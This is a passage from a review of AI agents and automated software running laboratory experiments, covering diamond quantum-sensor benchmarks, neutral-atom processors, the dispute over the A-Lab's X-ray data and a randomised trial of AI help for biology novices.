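where σₓ and σᵧ are the uncertainties in the two directions. The agent compared σ with the width of the scan, 53 micrometres, and flagged the estimate as unreliable. It correctly explained that the tip had pulled back after touching debris. It then used a statistical method to reconstruct a sharper image from the same scan, which put the estimate back in the right quadrant of the chip. Navigation took about 4 hours, compared with about 10 for a person using scripts.

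AIMS noticed and diagnosed its problems and recovered from them, but it had advantages that the agents at Boston College lacked. The arrows gave it an external reference for its position, and it could tell from σ when an estimate was bad. Its prompt included possible remedies, though it did not point out the uncertainties in advance. Debris is also a familiar problem for this kind of microscope, whereas a bent tip or a jammed motor was outside what the Boston College agents had learned.

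AIMS also dealt with ambiguous data on the patterns that electrons form in two twisted layers of molybdenum diselenide. Patterns that fill a third or two thirds of the available sites disappeared near 17 kelvin, but the half-filled pattern was still visible at 20 kelvin, the highest temperature measured. A classical model predicted the opposite order. A model that allowed electrons to hop between sites gave the right order but made the two-thirds pattern too stable. Unevenness in the sample also remained a possible explanation.

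The agent tested the better model further by asking for a more exact calculation, which also supported electron hopping, and a separate scan of the sample's shape. The scan showed that the measured point lay in a uniform region, so unevenness could not explain the order in which the patterns disappeared. Three physicists who scored reports without knowing who wrote them rated the agent's about as highly as the best human ones. Qiu and colleagues had supplied the question and the first two hypotheses, and had told the agent in its prompt to turn any remaining uncertainty into a specific test. They acknowledge that they have demonstrated AIMS on only one instrument and one type of material.

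An agent can also diagnose a problem correctly and still need a person. In *PACE-SIMS* (Ievlev, Hare and colleagues, 2026), an agent ran an instrument that identifies the atoms in a film by knocking them off with an ion beam. Each measurement destroys the spot it covers, so the plan set aside spare locations. After every measurement, the agent could accept the result, correct a setting and measure again elsewhere, repeat the measurement once, or stop and call the researcher.

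In a run of 35 measurements over 8.1 hours, the agent made three corrections that followed rules in the plan. It also diagnosed a fault in the ion source that nobody had programmed it to recognise. If it had met a problem it could not classify, the plan required it to stop and wait for the researcher, which would have kept it from using up more of the sample.

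## Judging weak signals from a diamond quantum sensor

An instrument can work properly and still return a signal barely stronger than its noise. An agent then has to decide whether the signal is real and what caused it. Isogawa, Okabe and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI for Scientific Reasoning in Autonomous Quantum Sensing Experiments*, studied such decisions at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Their agent ran live experiments with a diamond sensor, and they built two benchmarks from recorded data.

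### How a flaw in diamond becomes a sensor

A nitrogen-vacancy centre is a flaw in a diamond crystal where a nitrogen atom sits next to an empty site. Its electrons act together like a tiny magnet, called a spin. Laser light puts the spin into a known state and makes the centre glow. Microwaves at the resonance frequency flip the spin to a state in which the centre glows less brightly. For the transition used at MIT, this frequency is about 2.87 GHz plus 2.8 MHz for every gauss of magnetic field along the centre's axis. One of the experiments used a field of 359 gauss, which gives a frequency of about 3.88 GHz.

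In a resonance scan, the computer steps the microwaves through a range of frequencies and records the brightness at each one. A dip in brightness marks the resonance.

A Ramsey measurement is more sensitive. The computer applies two short microwave pulses separated by a waiting time t, then repeats this with other waiting times. The brightness oscillates as t increases:

brightness ≈ A + B × e^(−(t/T₂*)²) × cos(2πft)

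A is the average brightness, B is the size of the oscillation, and f is the difference between the microwave frequency and the resonance frequency. T₂* is the time over which the oscillation fades. The simulations in *Fast Single Nitrogen-Vacancy Center Ramsey Characterization using a Physics-Informed Neural Network* (2026) use a decay of this shape.

Operators usually shift the microwave frequency away from the resonance, for example by 1.5 MHz, to make the oscillation easy to see. This shift is called the detuning. If the resonance frequency from the earlier scan was off by 0.5 MHz, the oscillation appears at 1 or 2 MHz instead. A nearby atom of carbon-13, a rare magnetic form of carbon, can also add frequencies. An unexpected frequency could therefore come from a carbon-13 atom or from a calibration error.

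### Keeping the agent away from the hardware

The researchers asked the agent to find a centre aligned with the magnetic field, measure its T₂* and look for nearby carbon-13. The agent reads the project's records, writes short analysis programs and requests measurements, but it has no access to the instrument drivers. A request goes through these steps:

1. The agent writes a note with the purpose of the measurement, the signal and noise it expects, and how it will interpret the result.
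2. An ordinary program checks that no other job is waiting or running, that every number is within its allowed range and that the request obeys the safety rules.
3. A separate computer runs the job and saves the data. If the job fails, the agent receives a status message and a log.
4. The agent compares the result with what it expected and updates a summary of the project, which it reads before its next decision.

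The fixed code protects the equipment, much like APEXA's limits on motor commands. It cannot tell whether a permitted measurement makes scientific sense.

Isogawa and colleagues describe three projects, all with GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning effort. In one, which took 18.9 hours, the agent lost track of its first candidate centre and scanned the area again. It rejected a centre that showed no resonance and accepted one whose brightness dipped by about 14%. The Ramsey data then contained a weak feature that might have come from carbon-13, and the feature moved as expected when the agent changed the detuning.

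The agent then responded well to the ambiguous data by adding a different kind of measurement, which nobody had requested. It used a series of eight pulses that makes the sensor respond to magnetic fields oscillating at one chosen frequency. At this magnetic field strength, carbon-13 nuclei should produce a signal at about 384.6 kHz, which corresponds to a pulse timing of 1/(4 × 384.6 kHz), or 0.65 microseconds. The sensor responded close to that timing, and the agent reported carbon-13 as likely rather than certain.

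### How a sensible warning led to a calibration error

The longest project, at 22.2 hours, went less well. The agent's memory file contained a warning not to treat a successful curve fit as sufficient evidence of a resonance. This was sound advice, since a program can fit a dip to pure noise, and trust in automated fits is also central to the dispute over the A-Lab's X-ray data. But the warning was about whether a resonance exists, and the agent also applied it when deciding where the resonance was:

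1. The agent found a centre with a usable resonance and scanned it more finely to calibrate the frequency.
2. It could have fitted a curve to all the points and used the centre of the dip. It chose the single sampled point with the lowest brightness, at 3.8759 GHz.
3. The true minimum can lie between two sampled points, and noise can make the wrong point the lowest. The choice could therefore leave a calibration error.
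4. The agent took Ramsey measurements with detunings of 1.0 and 1.5 MHz. Any calibration error shifted the oscillation away from these values.
5. A later scan led the agent to change its chosen frequency to 3.8765 GHz, and it took a final Ramsey measurement there.
6. The agent did not consider a calibration error. It concluded that the data supported neither a reliable T₂* nor a nearby carbon-13 atom.
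7. A researcher advised it to consider a remaining offset. The agent reanalysed the final data, estimated a decay time of about 3 microseconds and reported a plausible carbon-13 signal.

The two chosen frequencies differ by 0.6 MHz. If the first was wrong by that amount, a measurement with a programmed detuning of 1.5 MHz would have oscillated at 0.9 or 2.1 MHz.

The scanner, the pulses and the control code all worked and the warning was correct, so this was an emergent failure. A narrower instruction might have prevented it, such as telling the agent to judge whether a resonance exists from the depth of the dip, and then to locate it with the fit. The size of the error is uncertain because the agent took no new measurements after receiving the advice, and its revised conclusions depend on the offset being real.

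### Recognising the calibration error

Isogawa and colleagues used this project to test whether agents in other runs would propose the missing explanation. They saved the project's files as they stood after each of its five Ramsey measurements. Given each saved version, an agent had to analyse the newest measurement and recommend the next step. It passed if it proposed that an error in the frequency calibration might have changed the detuning. The prompt did not mention this possibility.

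Each model had 20 attempts at each of the five points, so the table shows passes out of 100:

| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 11 | 16 |
| Medium | 13 | 17 | 42 |
| High | 17 | 21 | 55 |
| Highest | 20 | 34 | 49 |

Newer models did better at every setting, and more reasoning usually helped. GPT-5.6 Sol's drop from 55 to 49 is small enough to be due to chance. All three models failed every attempt on the fourth measurement. Many of those responses mentioned that a feature moved with the detuning but did not attribute the remaining offset to calibration. Without that measurement, GPT-5.6 Sol's best result would be 55 out of 80, or 69%.

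The difference between a passing and a failing response can be small. The first measurement had a detuning of 1.5 MHz. One response noted a feature near 0.95 MHz but called it statistically unsupported, and it was marked as a fail. Another suggested that the detuning was off by roughly 0.5 MHz, and it passed.

All five points come from a project with a suspected calibration error, so an agent that suggested such an error after every Ramsey measurement would score 100 without understanding any of them. The scores measure how often a model thinks of this explanation, but not how often it would suggest it wrongly. The team's other benchmark provides better evidence about false conclusions.

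### Detecting resonances that aren't there

In the detection benchmark, an agent had to say whether each of 96 recorded scans contained a resonance. Each scan had 21 frequencies spaced 5 MHz apart. In 24 scans, the centre was aligned with the magnetic field and its resonance lay within the scanned range. In the other 72, the centre pointed in another direction and its resonance lay outside that range. The correct answers therefore come from the known set-up rather than from someone's reading of the data. The agent judged every scan three times at each setting.

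The researchers varied the information in the prompt. One version had only the data and the pulse sequence. Another added facts about the equipment, including that a full spin flip changes the brightness by about 22%. The last version had the same facts and required the agent to calculate or simulate the expected signal before answering. The table gives the share of scans without a resonance in which the agent reported one, at the lowest and highest reasoning effort:

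| Information in the prompt | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse sequence only | 1.4% → 16.7% | 14.8% → 53.2% | 26.9% → 45.4% |
| Facts about the equipment | 1.4% → 8.3% | 6.9% → 6.5% | 9.3% → 2.3% |
| Facts and a required calculation | 3.2% → 0.9% | 3.7% → 0.5% | 0.9% → 0.5% |

When the models had only the pulse sequence, more reasoning made all three worse. One of 21 noisy points is always the lowest, and an agent that doesn't know how deep a real dip should be can usually find a reason to treat that point as one. This readiness to propose explanations may also have helped the models find the calibration error. With the required calculation, false detections stayed between 0% and 3.7% at every setting.

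The calculation accounts for only part of the improvement. For GPT-5.5 at its highest effort, the facts alone reduced false detections from 53.2% to 6.5%, and adding the calculation reduced them to 0.5%. The team did not test requiring the calculation without the facts, which might have helped much less.

The ranking of the models also depended on the prompt. At low effort with only the pulse sequence, GPT-5.4 judged 95% of scans correctly, GPT-5.5 89% and GPT-5.6 Sol 80%, the reverse of their ranking by calibration error. When the models had to calculate the expected signal, the order reversed again, but the gaps were small: GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99%, GPT-5.5 97% and GPT-5.4 95%. A laboratory that chose its model by the calibration test would have picked GPT-5.6 Sol, the least accurate of the three at detecting resonances when given only the pulse sequence.

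The agents did far better when they could compare scans. Isogawa and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 all 96 scans in one prompt, without the correct answers. At the highest effort with only the pulse sequence, it made 3 false detections in 216 decisions, compared with 115 when it saw the scans one at a time. The other scans show how deep a dip noise alone can produce.

A simple threshold of 13.2% also classifies all 96 scans correctly, because the deepest dip without a resonance was 12.7% and the shallowest with one was 15.4%. The researchers found this rule afterwards, and it may fail on new data. It needs care because the centre accepted in their live experiment had a dip of about 14%, which falls between those two values, where the benchmark has no examples. They suggest that agents should form hypotheses and choose which checks to run, while tested code performs the routine ones.

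Models also tend to interpret images of plots as showing success. *QCalEval* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 243 sets of calibration plots for quantum devices, 57 of them from real hardware. The models classified 61% of the cases with poorly chosen settings as normal. GPT-5.4 scored 91 out of 100 for describing the plots but only 55 for judging whether a fitted curve was reliable. Labelled examples raised Claude Opus 4.6's score for diagnosing problems from 60.5 to 89.4, but lowered Qwen3.5-9B's by 18 points.

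### What a reported detection is worth

Someone who reads an agent's report doesn't know which scans contain a resonance. The reader needs the share of reported detections that are true, which the false detection rate alone does not give. With three judgments per scan, the benchmark has 72 decisions about scans with a resonance and 216 about scans without one. With only the pulse sequence and the highest effort, GPT-5.6 Sol detected all 72 and made 98 false detections. The share that was true is

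72 / (72 + 98) ≈ 42%

so a reader who trusted every detection would be wrong more often than right. The worst result with the required calculation was 8 false detections, from GPT-5.5 at low effort, again with all 72 real ones found. In that case 72 of 80 detections, or 90%, were true.

The likelihood ratio from the first section gives the same result. GPT-5.6 Sol is about 2.2 times (216/98) as likely to report a resonance when one is present as when none is. For GPT-5.5 with the calculation, the ratio is 27 (216/8). A quarter of the scans contain a resonance, so the odds that one is present start at 1 to 3. Multiplying by 27 raises them to 9 to 1 when GPT-5.5 reports a resonance.

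It is reasonable to start by assuming that a quarter of the candidates in this search have a resonance, because a nitrogen-vacancy centre can point along any of four directions in the crystal. The same agent's detections would be less reliable if resonances were rarer. If only one candidate in 20 had a resonance, about 59% of detections would be true with the calculation and about 10% without it.

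The 288 decisions were based on only 96 scans, so these figures are less precise than they would be with 288 independent decisions. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.6 Sol's false detection rate is 36% to 55%. Across that range, between about 38% and 48% of its detections would be correct.

### A smooth run that measured the wrong quantity

A signal can be real and still not answer the question being asked. In *Lowering the implementation barrier of neutral-atom quantum computing with agentic workflows*, Dalyac, Dauphin and colleagues (2026) had an agent run experiments on quantum processors built by Pasqal. These processors hold individual atoms in a chosen arrangement and excite them with lasers. The agent, which used Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, designed each experiment, simulated it and sent it to the machine.

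Setting up this well-known experiment went quickly. The agent correctly reported that the hardware could not produce the state the researchers first requested. Jobs for a feasible alternative were running in less than an hour, after three messages from the researchers.

A harder task started from a theory paper about atoms in a triangular grid. In one predicted state, a third of the atoms are excited in a regular pattern. The agent kept one suitable measure of the pattern but replaced the paper's main measure with the average excitation. The average cannot identify the pattern, because it is the same whether 33 excited atoms out of 99 form a pattern or are scattered at random.

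The correct measure divides the grid into three interlocking sets of sites and gives each excited atom an arrow pointing at 0, 120 or 240 degrees, depending on its set. Its value is 3/N times the length of the arrows' sum, where N is the number of atoms. The value is 1 if all 33 excited atoms belong to one set, and 0 if each set has 11, because the arrows then cancel. The length must be calculated separately for each run, because the pattern can settle on a different set each time and the arrows would cancel in an average over runs.

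The problem produced no error message, and the data looked plausible. Dalyac and colleagues noticed it because they knew the physics. The whole task took 43 exchanges with the agent. The final measurements showed the predicted pattern at about half the theoretical strength. The researchers attribute the difference to the small number of atoms, imperfect control and noise.

In a third task, the agent mistook an error in its own workflow for a hardware fault. It was using the atoms to colour the points of a graph, and many results seemed to break the rule that linked points must have different colours. The software had attached results to the wrong atoms because the list of atom positions and the list of results were in different orders, but the agent diagnosed unwanted excitation of neighbouring atoms. *Autonomous Quantum Simulation through Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a similar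 silent failure in pure computation, where an output looked complete although nearly all of its phase diagram was marked as unknown or an error.

### Whether recorded data can stand in for live experiments

Recorded data made the MIT benchmarks possible. The three live projects took 47 hours in total and produced one clear example of the calibration problem. The team collected 1,200 judgments about that problem and 10,368 about resonances from stored files, which was enough to compare models and prompts without using the instrument.

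In a live experiment, however, an agent that doubts a dip can scan again, which a recording does not allow. If noise alone determines which of the 21 points is lowest, two independent scans will have the same lowest point only about 5% of the time. A later Ramsey measurement might also reveal a false detection. The detection benchmark may therefore overstate how many false resonances would reach a final report, though each would still take up instrument time.

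Gomez, Bittner and colleagues (2026) ran into this limit in *HERA* when they replayed part of a live experiment on thin graphene devices. Six models received the records up to the main measurement and had to design it. Of 300 replays, 61 ended without a main-measurement design to score, almost always because the model designed another quick check first. A live agent would have received the check's result and continued, but the replay could not show whether the extra check was wise.

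Tests on recorded data also miss mistakes about where to measure. In another live experiment by Gomez and colleagues, an agent searched for superconductivity in a device known to superconduct. It covered only part of the available range and concluded that the device did not superconduct. After one message from the operator pointing out the unexplored part, it found the superconducting region. An agent could not make this mistake in the MIT benchmark, because somebody else had already chosen the range of every scan.

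An agent's own actions can also change later readings. *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (Reed, Daly and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that calibrated a diamond sensor for detecting hydrogen in water, running 151 experiments over 20.8 unattended hours. When the agent tested the sensor with an artificial signal, it recovered the known frequency to within 0.04 Hz. But the hydrogen signal drifted by tens of hertz. After at least 30 minutes without the microwave treatment that strengthens the signal, its frequency was 32 to 36 Hz higher. The agent suggested that the treatment might be changing the magnetic field, but its tests were inconclusive. A fixed recording contains only the drift that followed the original sequence of actions, so it cannot show what a different sequence would have caused.

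Recorded data are better suited to checking an agent's claims. An independent audit of the Maryland experiment recalculated all 34 scored measurements from the raw data and reproduced the best result, an uncertainty of 0.97 Hz. It rejected the agent's claim to have replicated that result, because ten runs at the same settings had a median uncertainty of 1.47 Hz and drift limited nine of them.

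## The A-Lab and the dispute over its X-ray data

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted over 17 days. Its software proposed recipes, identified each product from X-ray measurements and decided what to try next. The A-Lab used specialised machine-learning models and predates the language-model agents in the earlier sections. But its measurements could also fit more than one explanation, and other chemists soon disputed what the robots had made.

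### How a powder pattern identifies a compound

The atoms in a crystal form regularly spaced layers, and X-rays reflect strongly from these layers only at certain angles. The angles follow Bragg's law,

λ = 2d sin θ

where λ is the wavelength, d is the distance between layers and θ is the angle between the beam and the layers. The grains in a powder point in every direction, so a scan records all the reflections as a row of peaks. The positions of the peaks depend on the distances between layers, and their heights depend on which atoms sit where, because atoms with more electrons scatter X-rays more strongly.

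One of the A-Lab's targets was Mg₃NiO₄. In the predicted structure, magnesium and nickel each have their own fixed sites, and the pattern repeats every 0.420 nanometres. For X-rays with a wavelength of 0.154 nanometres, Bragg's law gives a peak at 2θ = 21.1°. If magnesium and nickel instead share the same sites at random, this peak disappears, because the layers halfway between the repeating layers match them on average and their reflections cancel.

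In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) found no peak at 21.1° in the published pattern. The spacing was also about three quarters of the way from nickel oxide's to magnesium oxide's, as expected for a random mixture with three magnesium atoms for each nickel atom. Chemists have studied such mixtures for decades.

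The difference is often much harder to see. In Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃, the atoms that could be ordered or random are tin and antimony. X-rays barely distinguish them because tin has 50 electrons and antimony has 51, so the two versions have almost identical patterns. The random version has been known since the 1980s. For another target, MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, ordering should add a peak at 9.3°, but the A-Lab's scans started at 10°.

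Mixtures cause a similar problem, because a mixture's pattern is the sum of its ingredients' patterns. The A-Lab reported making K₂TiCr(PO₄)₃, but the A-Lab's fit left several peaks unexplained. Leeman and colleagues could explain those peaks with a mixture of chromium oxide and a known chromium-free compound that has the same structure as K₂TiCr(PO₄)₃.

### How the A-Lab interpreted its results

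The corrected version of the paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, describes the process, which for each target went roughly as follows:

1. The researchers picked a compound from the Materials Project, a database of calculated structures. It had to be stable or nearly so according to the calculations and absent from the main database of experimentally known crystals.
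2. A model trained on published recipes proposed up to five sets of ingredients. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them, held them at the highest temperature for four hours and ground the product.
3. An instrument scanned the powder for eight minutes.
4. A neural network compared the scan with simulated patterns of the target and of known compounds containing some of the same elements. It made 100 predictions, each with half of its connections switched off at random. The most frequent answer won, and its share of the votes became the confidence.
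5. A second program fitted the pattern in more detail and estimated how much of each compound was present.
6. If the target made up more than half of the product, the search ended. Otherwise the software used what it had learned about the by-products to choose another recipe.

The fifth step automates Rietveld refinement, which calculates a pattern from assumed structures and adjusts properties such as their dimensions and proportions until the result resembles the measurement. A common measure of the remaining mismatch is

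R_wp = √( Σ wᵢ (measuredᵢ − calculatedᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ measuredᵢ² )

where the sums run over all points in the scan and wᵢ is the weight given to each point. According to Szymanski and colleagues' supplement, the program had learned by trial and error to make R_wp small. Its training data were eight patterns of a single compound, Li₂MnO₃, and in a test on mixtures of two other compounds it found about the right proportions.

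A small R_wp means that the assumed structures can reproduce the pattern, but other structures might reproduce it equally well. The program could also change a crystal's dimensions by up to 10% before a safeguard reset them. The dimensions of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide crystals differ by only 1%, so the program could stretch a target enough to match its peaks to those of a similar compound. When the automated fit was poor, the researchers analysed the pattern by hand and sometimes replaced the ordered target with a disordered version.

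The robots were fairly reliable. Over 18 months and 2,455 samples, about 3.9% of operations ended in an exception that paused the task until a person intervened. But a wrong fit to the X-ray data caused no pause, and the software used that fit to decide whether to continue.

### The critique

Leeman and colleagues, who worked at Princeton University and University College London, examined 43 claimed compounds. These included two that the A-Lab's researchers had finished by hand. In 36 cases, the target supposedly made up at least half of the product, and the critique found at least one of four problems in 35 of them:

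| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The fit is very poor and often misses strong peaks | 18 |
| The fitted structure differs from the predicted one | 8 |
| The prediction requires ordered atoms, but nothing shows that they are ordered, and a random version is already known | 24 |
| The compound is already in the database of known crystals | 3 |

Leeman and colleagues accepted that the A-Lab had made three of its 58 targets, a success rate of 5%. They concluded that it had discovered no new materials, because other researchers had already reported those three.

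The critics mainly argue that a claim of a new material has to rule out the known ones. When ordered and disordered versions of a material would produce nearly the same X-ray pattern, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, so the disordered version remains more likely if chemists have already made it from similar ingredients.

For most of the compounds, this shows only that the evidence was insufficient, so the ordered version might still have been present. Mg₃NiO₄ is a stronger case because a peak that the ordered structure requires was missing. Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs, did not refit every pattern, and do not claim that their own fits are definitive.

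The compound that Leeman and colleagues found most convincing, CaFe₂P₂O₉, came from the A-Lab's automated search for better recipes. The first recipes melted at 1,100 °C. At 800 °C, they produced two phosphates that had little tendency to react further. The software searched for ingredients that might avoid this pair and found a route through a different intermediate compound, with an estimated yield of 75% at 1,000 °C. The method worked here, although the compound also occurs in nature as a mineral, which other researchers described in 2023.

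### Two explanations for one sample

The X-ray pattern for Ba₂ZrSnO₆ can support different conclusions. The A-Lab counted the target as the main product, but its published fit left several large peaks unexplained. The fit also used a structure with zirconium and tin placed at random, whereas they alternate regularly in the predicted structure.

Leeman and colleagues explained all the obvious peaks with a mixture of four known substances. By weight, 44% was BaSnO₃, which contains no zirconium, and 21% was a known version of the target in which equal amounts of zirconium and tin are arranged at random. The remaining 35% was tin oxide and zirconium oxide, two of the starting materials, so in this explanation the reaction was incomplete.

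The mixture matches the peaks better, but it seems to be an incomplete explanation too, because its proportions don't match the recipe. The target has one barium atom for every atom of zirconium or tin, so the starting powders should have had the same ratio. In the proportions given, the four substances contain fewer than half as many barium atoms as zirconium and tin atoms combined. The missing barium might have been in a glassy material, which produces no sharp peaks, or the estimated weights could be wrong.

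Further measurements could settle the matter. Mapping the elements with an electron microscope could show whether zirconium and tin occur together or in separate grains. Measuring the sample's average composition would not help, because unreacted ingredients have the same average as the finished compound. Testing whether the atoms are ordered would require looking for the small extra peaks that ordering produces. An eight-minute scan might miss these peaks, which are weak because tin and zirconium scatter X-rays similarly.

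### The correction and the remaining disagreement

The A-Lab's researchers first replied that the materials were new to the A-Lab, even if other chemists had made them before. According to Leeman and colleagues, the researchers also conceded that the system did not match human standards, but argued that it could quickly prove that a substance can be made. Leeman and colleagues rejected this defence because they thought the data did not prove that either.

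In *Author Correction*, published in *Nature* in 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues acknowledge that readers could misinterpret the original claims of novelty, which they say meant new to the prediction platform. The A-Lab paper's title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials". They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, which left 40 reported successes among 57 targets. After refitting the patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 and classified four as inconclusive. Reviewers assessed the new analysis. The official success rate is now 63%, down from 71%.

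The gap between 63% and the critics' 5% comes partly from different definitions. The corrected paper counts a target as made if the product has the right composition and structure, even if some atoms are randomly arranged. It also counts samples in which the target is only a minor ingredient. Leeman and colleagues object that ordered and random versions can differ in important properties, such as magnetism and conductivity, and that the random versions were mostly known already. The broader definition may be reasonable for testing whether the robots can make a given composition, but it is too broad for a claim of discovery.

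Szymanski and colleagues say that all 36 patterns fit satisfactorily only if the target is included, but the critique offers known alternatives for many of them. The correction used the original scans, so fitting by hand could correct the software's mistakes but not add information that the scans didn't record.

The corrected supplement lists published reports of the target or a close relative for 44 of the 57 targets. The A-Lab or its researchers reported making 38 of these 44 (86%), counting the inconclusive cases and the two compounds finished by hand. They reported making only four of the 13 targets without such reports (31%), and Leeman and colleagues considered the evidence inadequate for all four. Compounds with known relatives may be easier to make, and the researchers may have searched the literature more thoroughly for successful targets. In either case, the overall success rate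 is weak evidence of how the A-Lab would perform on compounds unlike any that chemists have made.

### When a system scores its own work

A laboratory that identifies its own products does not observe its success rate directly. If p is the true success rate, t is the share of real successes that the analysis recognises and f is the share of failures that it mistakes for successes, then

reported success rate = p × t + (1 − p) × f

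Suppose laboratory A makes 30% of its targets and laboratory B makes 20%. Both recognise every real success, but A's analysis also counts 10% of its failures as successes, and B's counts 50%. A then reports a success rate of 37% and B reports 60%, so B looks better even though it makes fewer of its targets. Repeating the experiments would not reveal this error if the same software judged every sample.

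The software's mistakes can also affect which experiments are run. The A-Lab stopped trying recipes once it estimated that more than half of the product was the target. If the four-part explanation of Ba₂ZrSnO₆ is right, it stopped while much of the sample was still unreacted powder. The software's analysis could support the expected answer without showing that the alternatives were less likely, much as some agents saw resonances in noise from the diamond sensor. Only a measurement or analysis that doesn't share the software's errors could reveal how often this happened.

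### An agent that could decline to give a value

Wakabayashi and Ogawa (2026), in *Autonomous adaptive spectral analysis with an LLM agent for self-driving laboratories*, tested an agent that was explicitly allowed to report no result. They used stored measurements of 203 gallium oxide thin films from an earlier automated experiment at the Japanese company NTT.

The measurements show how much light of each energy passes through a film. Absorption rises sharply near an energy called the band gap, but imperfect films also absorb some light just below it. In this region, the absorption α often follows

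ln α = E / E_U + C

where E is the energy of the light and C is a constant. E_U, the Urbach energy, describes how gradually the absorption fades. A lower value usually indicates a better film. An ordinary program plots ln α against E and looks for a straight section just below the band gap. The section must have at least eight points and an R² of at least 0.995, where 1 means a perfect straight line.

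The program found a value for 183 films and failed on 20. The agent, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, then reviewed every result. It could accept the value, change the settings slightly and run the program again, or report that the data supported no value. It was not allowed to change the data, lower the R² requirement below 0.989 or make more than three attempts. It accepted all 183 existing values, recovered 16 of the 20 missing ones and gave no value for the other four.

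In sample 11, for example, the absorption had several broad shoulders instead of one clear edge. The program had still estimated a band gap by extending a line 0.64 electronvolts beyond the data it had fitted. The agent recognised that there was no clear edge, tried three permitted changes and declined to give an Urbach energy.

This was the right kind of response, but it is less clear how much the agent's judgement contributed. In 13 of the 16 recovered cases, it lowered the R² requirement, alone or with another change. In three of the four cases without a value, the best fit it reported was still below 0.989. A simple program that tried all the permitted settings might have made nearly the same decisions, but Wakabayashi and Ogawa did not test one.

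Checks on the recovered values were also limited. The agent moved the edges of the fitted section slightly to see whether the answer changed, and it recorded its reasons. These precautions are useful, but the agent was checking its own work. Wakabayashi and Ogawa do not report comparing its 16 values or four refusals with independent expert judgements or known correct answers. Some comparison might have been possible, because the agent's instructions mention archived values and refusals from the earlier work, which it was not allowed to see.

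At least one recovered value looks doubtful. For sample 177, the agent reported an Urbach energy of 1,573 millielectronvolts, while the other recovered values were between 146 and 585. The fit used nine points across only 72 millielectronvolts. With such a high Urbach energy, absorption changes by less than 5% over that range, so it is hard to tell an exponential tail from almost any other gentle slope. The agent noted that wider sections were curved but accepted the value. A self-driving laboratory might have used this number to choose its next experiment.

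The agent's decision to accept all 183 existing values is also hard to interpret. The values may all have been sound, or the agent may accept any fit that the program completes. Wakabayashi and Ogawa acknowledge that their study does not show whether the agent can recognise a completed fit with the wrong physical meaning. That was the problem with the A-Lab's disputed compounds, for which the software also returned an answer. Adding spectra for which the program completes an incorrect fit would test whether the agent can catch such errors.

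## A randomised trial of AI help for novices in a biology laboratory

In most biology laboratories, people still do the bench work by hand, and a language model can only advise them. A trial in the summer of 2025 tested whether the knowledge models show on written benchmarks helps beginners do this work. About half of the 153 participants could consult the leading models of the time. Because the models did not operate equipment, the trial is only indirect evidence about tool-use benchmarks. It does test an assumption behind them, that systems which answer well in a controlled test will also be useful in a laboratory.

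### What the models scored on paper

The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about why an experiment went wrong and how to fix it. Leading virologists averaged 22% on the portions they took, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. One of the trial's senior authors, writing for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialities. Trial participants could use o3 from the first day.

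Models also help beginners with written tasks. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study of eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, in which novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. Scale Labs, which helped run that study, reports that the novices with models beat trained experts on several benchmarks.

On the virology test, novices with models scored 28%, while the latest models scored 55% to 61% on their own. The comparison is rough because the models tested alone may have been newer than those the novices used, but it suggests that people can fail to use much of a model's ability even before they start lab work.

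### Eight weeks at the bench

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone first took a four-hour course in using language models.

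The participants then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone, without written protocols or a teacher, and chose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. They could repeat a task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Three of the five tasks formed a core sequence: keeping human cells growing, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), and producing a virus that cannot multiply on its own. Before the trial, the team registered completion of all three as the main outcome. The table combines that result with the rates for each task from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial.

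| Task | Internet and models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate pipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest (P = 0.059), and the group with models also succeeded at it about six days earlier. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with models and 62.5% of those without succeeded at cell culture, a significant difference. But this analysis excludes people who dropped out after random assignment, so the two groups may no longer have been comparable. It was also one of many comparisons.

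Hong and colleagues then split four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of these steps, the share of people who completed the step was larger in the group with models than in the group without. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the steps within a task are done in order. Anyone who reaches the fifth step has completed the first four, so an early lead can show up in several later counts.

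### What nine completions can show

The main comparison depends on the nine participants who succeeded. If one more participant with models had succeeded and one fewer without them, the success rates would have been 6.5% and 5.3%, and the models would have appeared to help.

The ratio of the two observed rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% of beginners succeed with the internet alone, this interval puts the success rate with models between 1.6% and 17%. The result is therefore compatible with models reducing a beginner's chance of success by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

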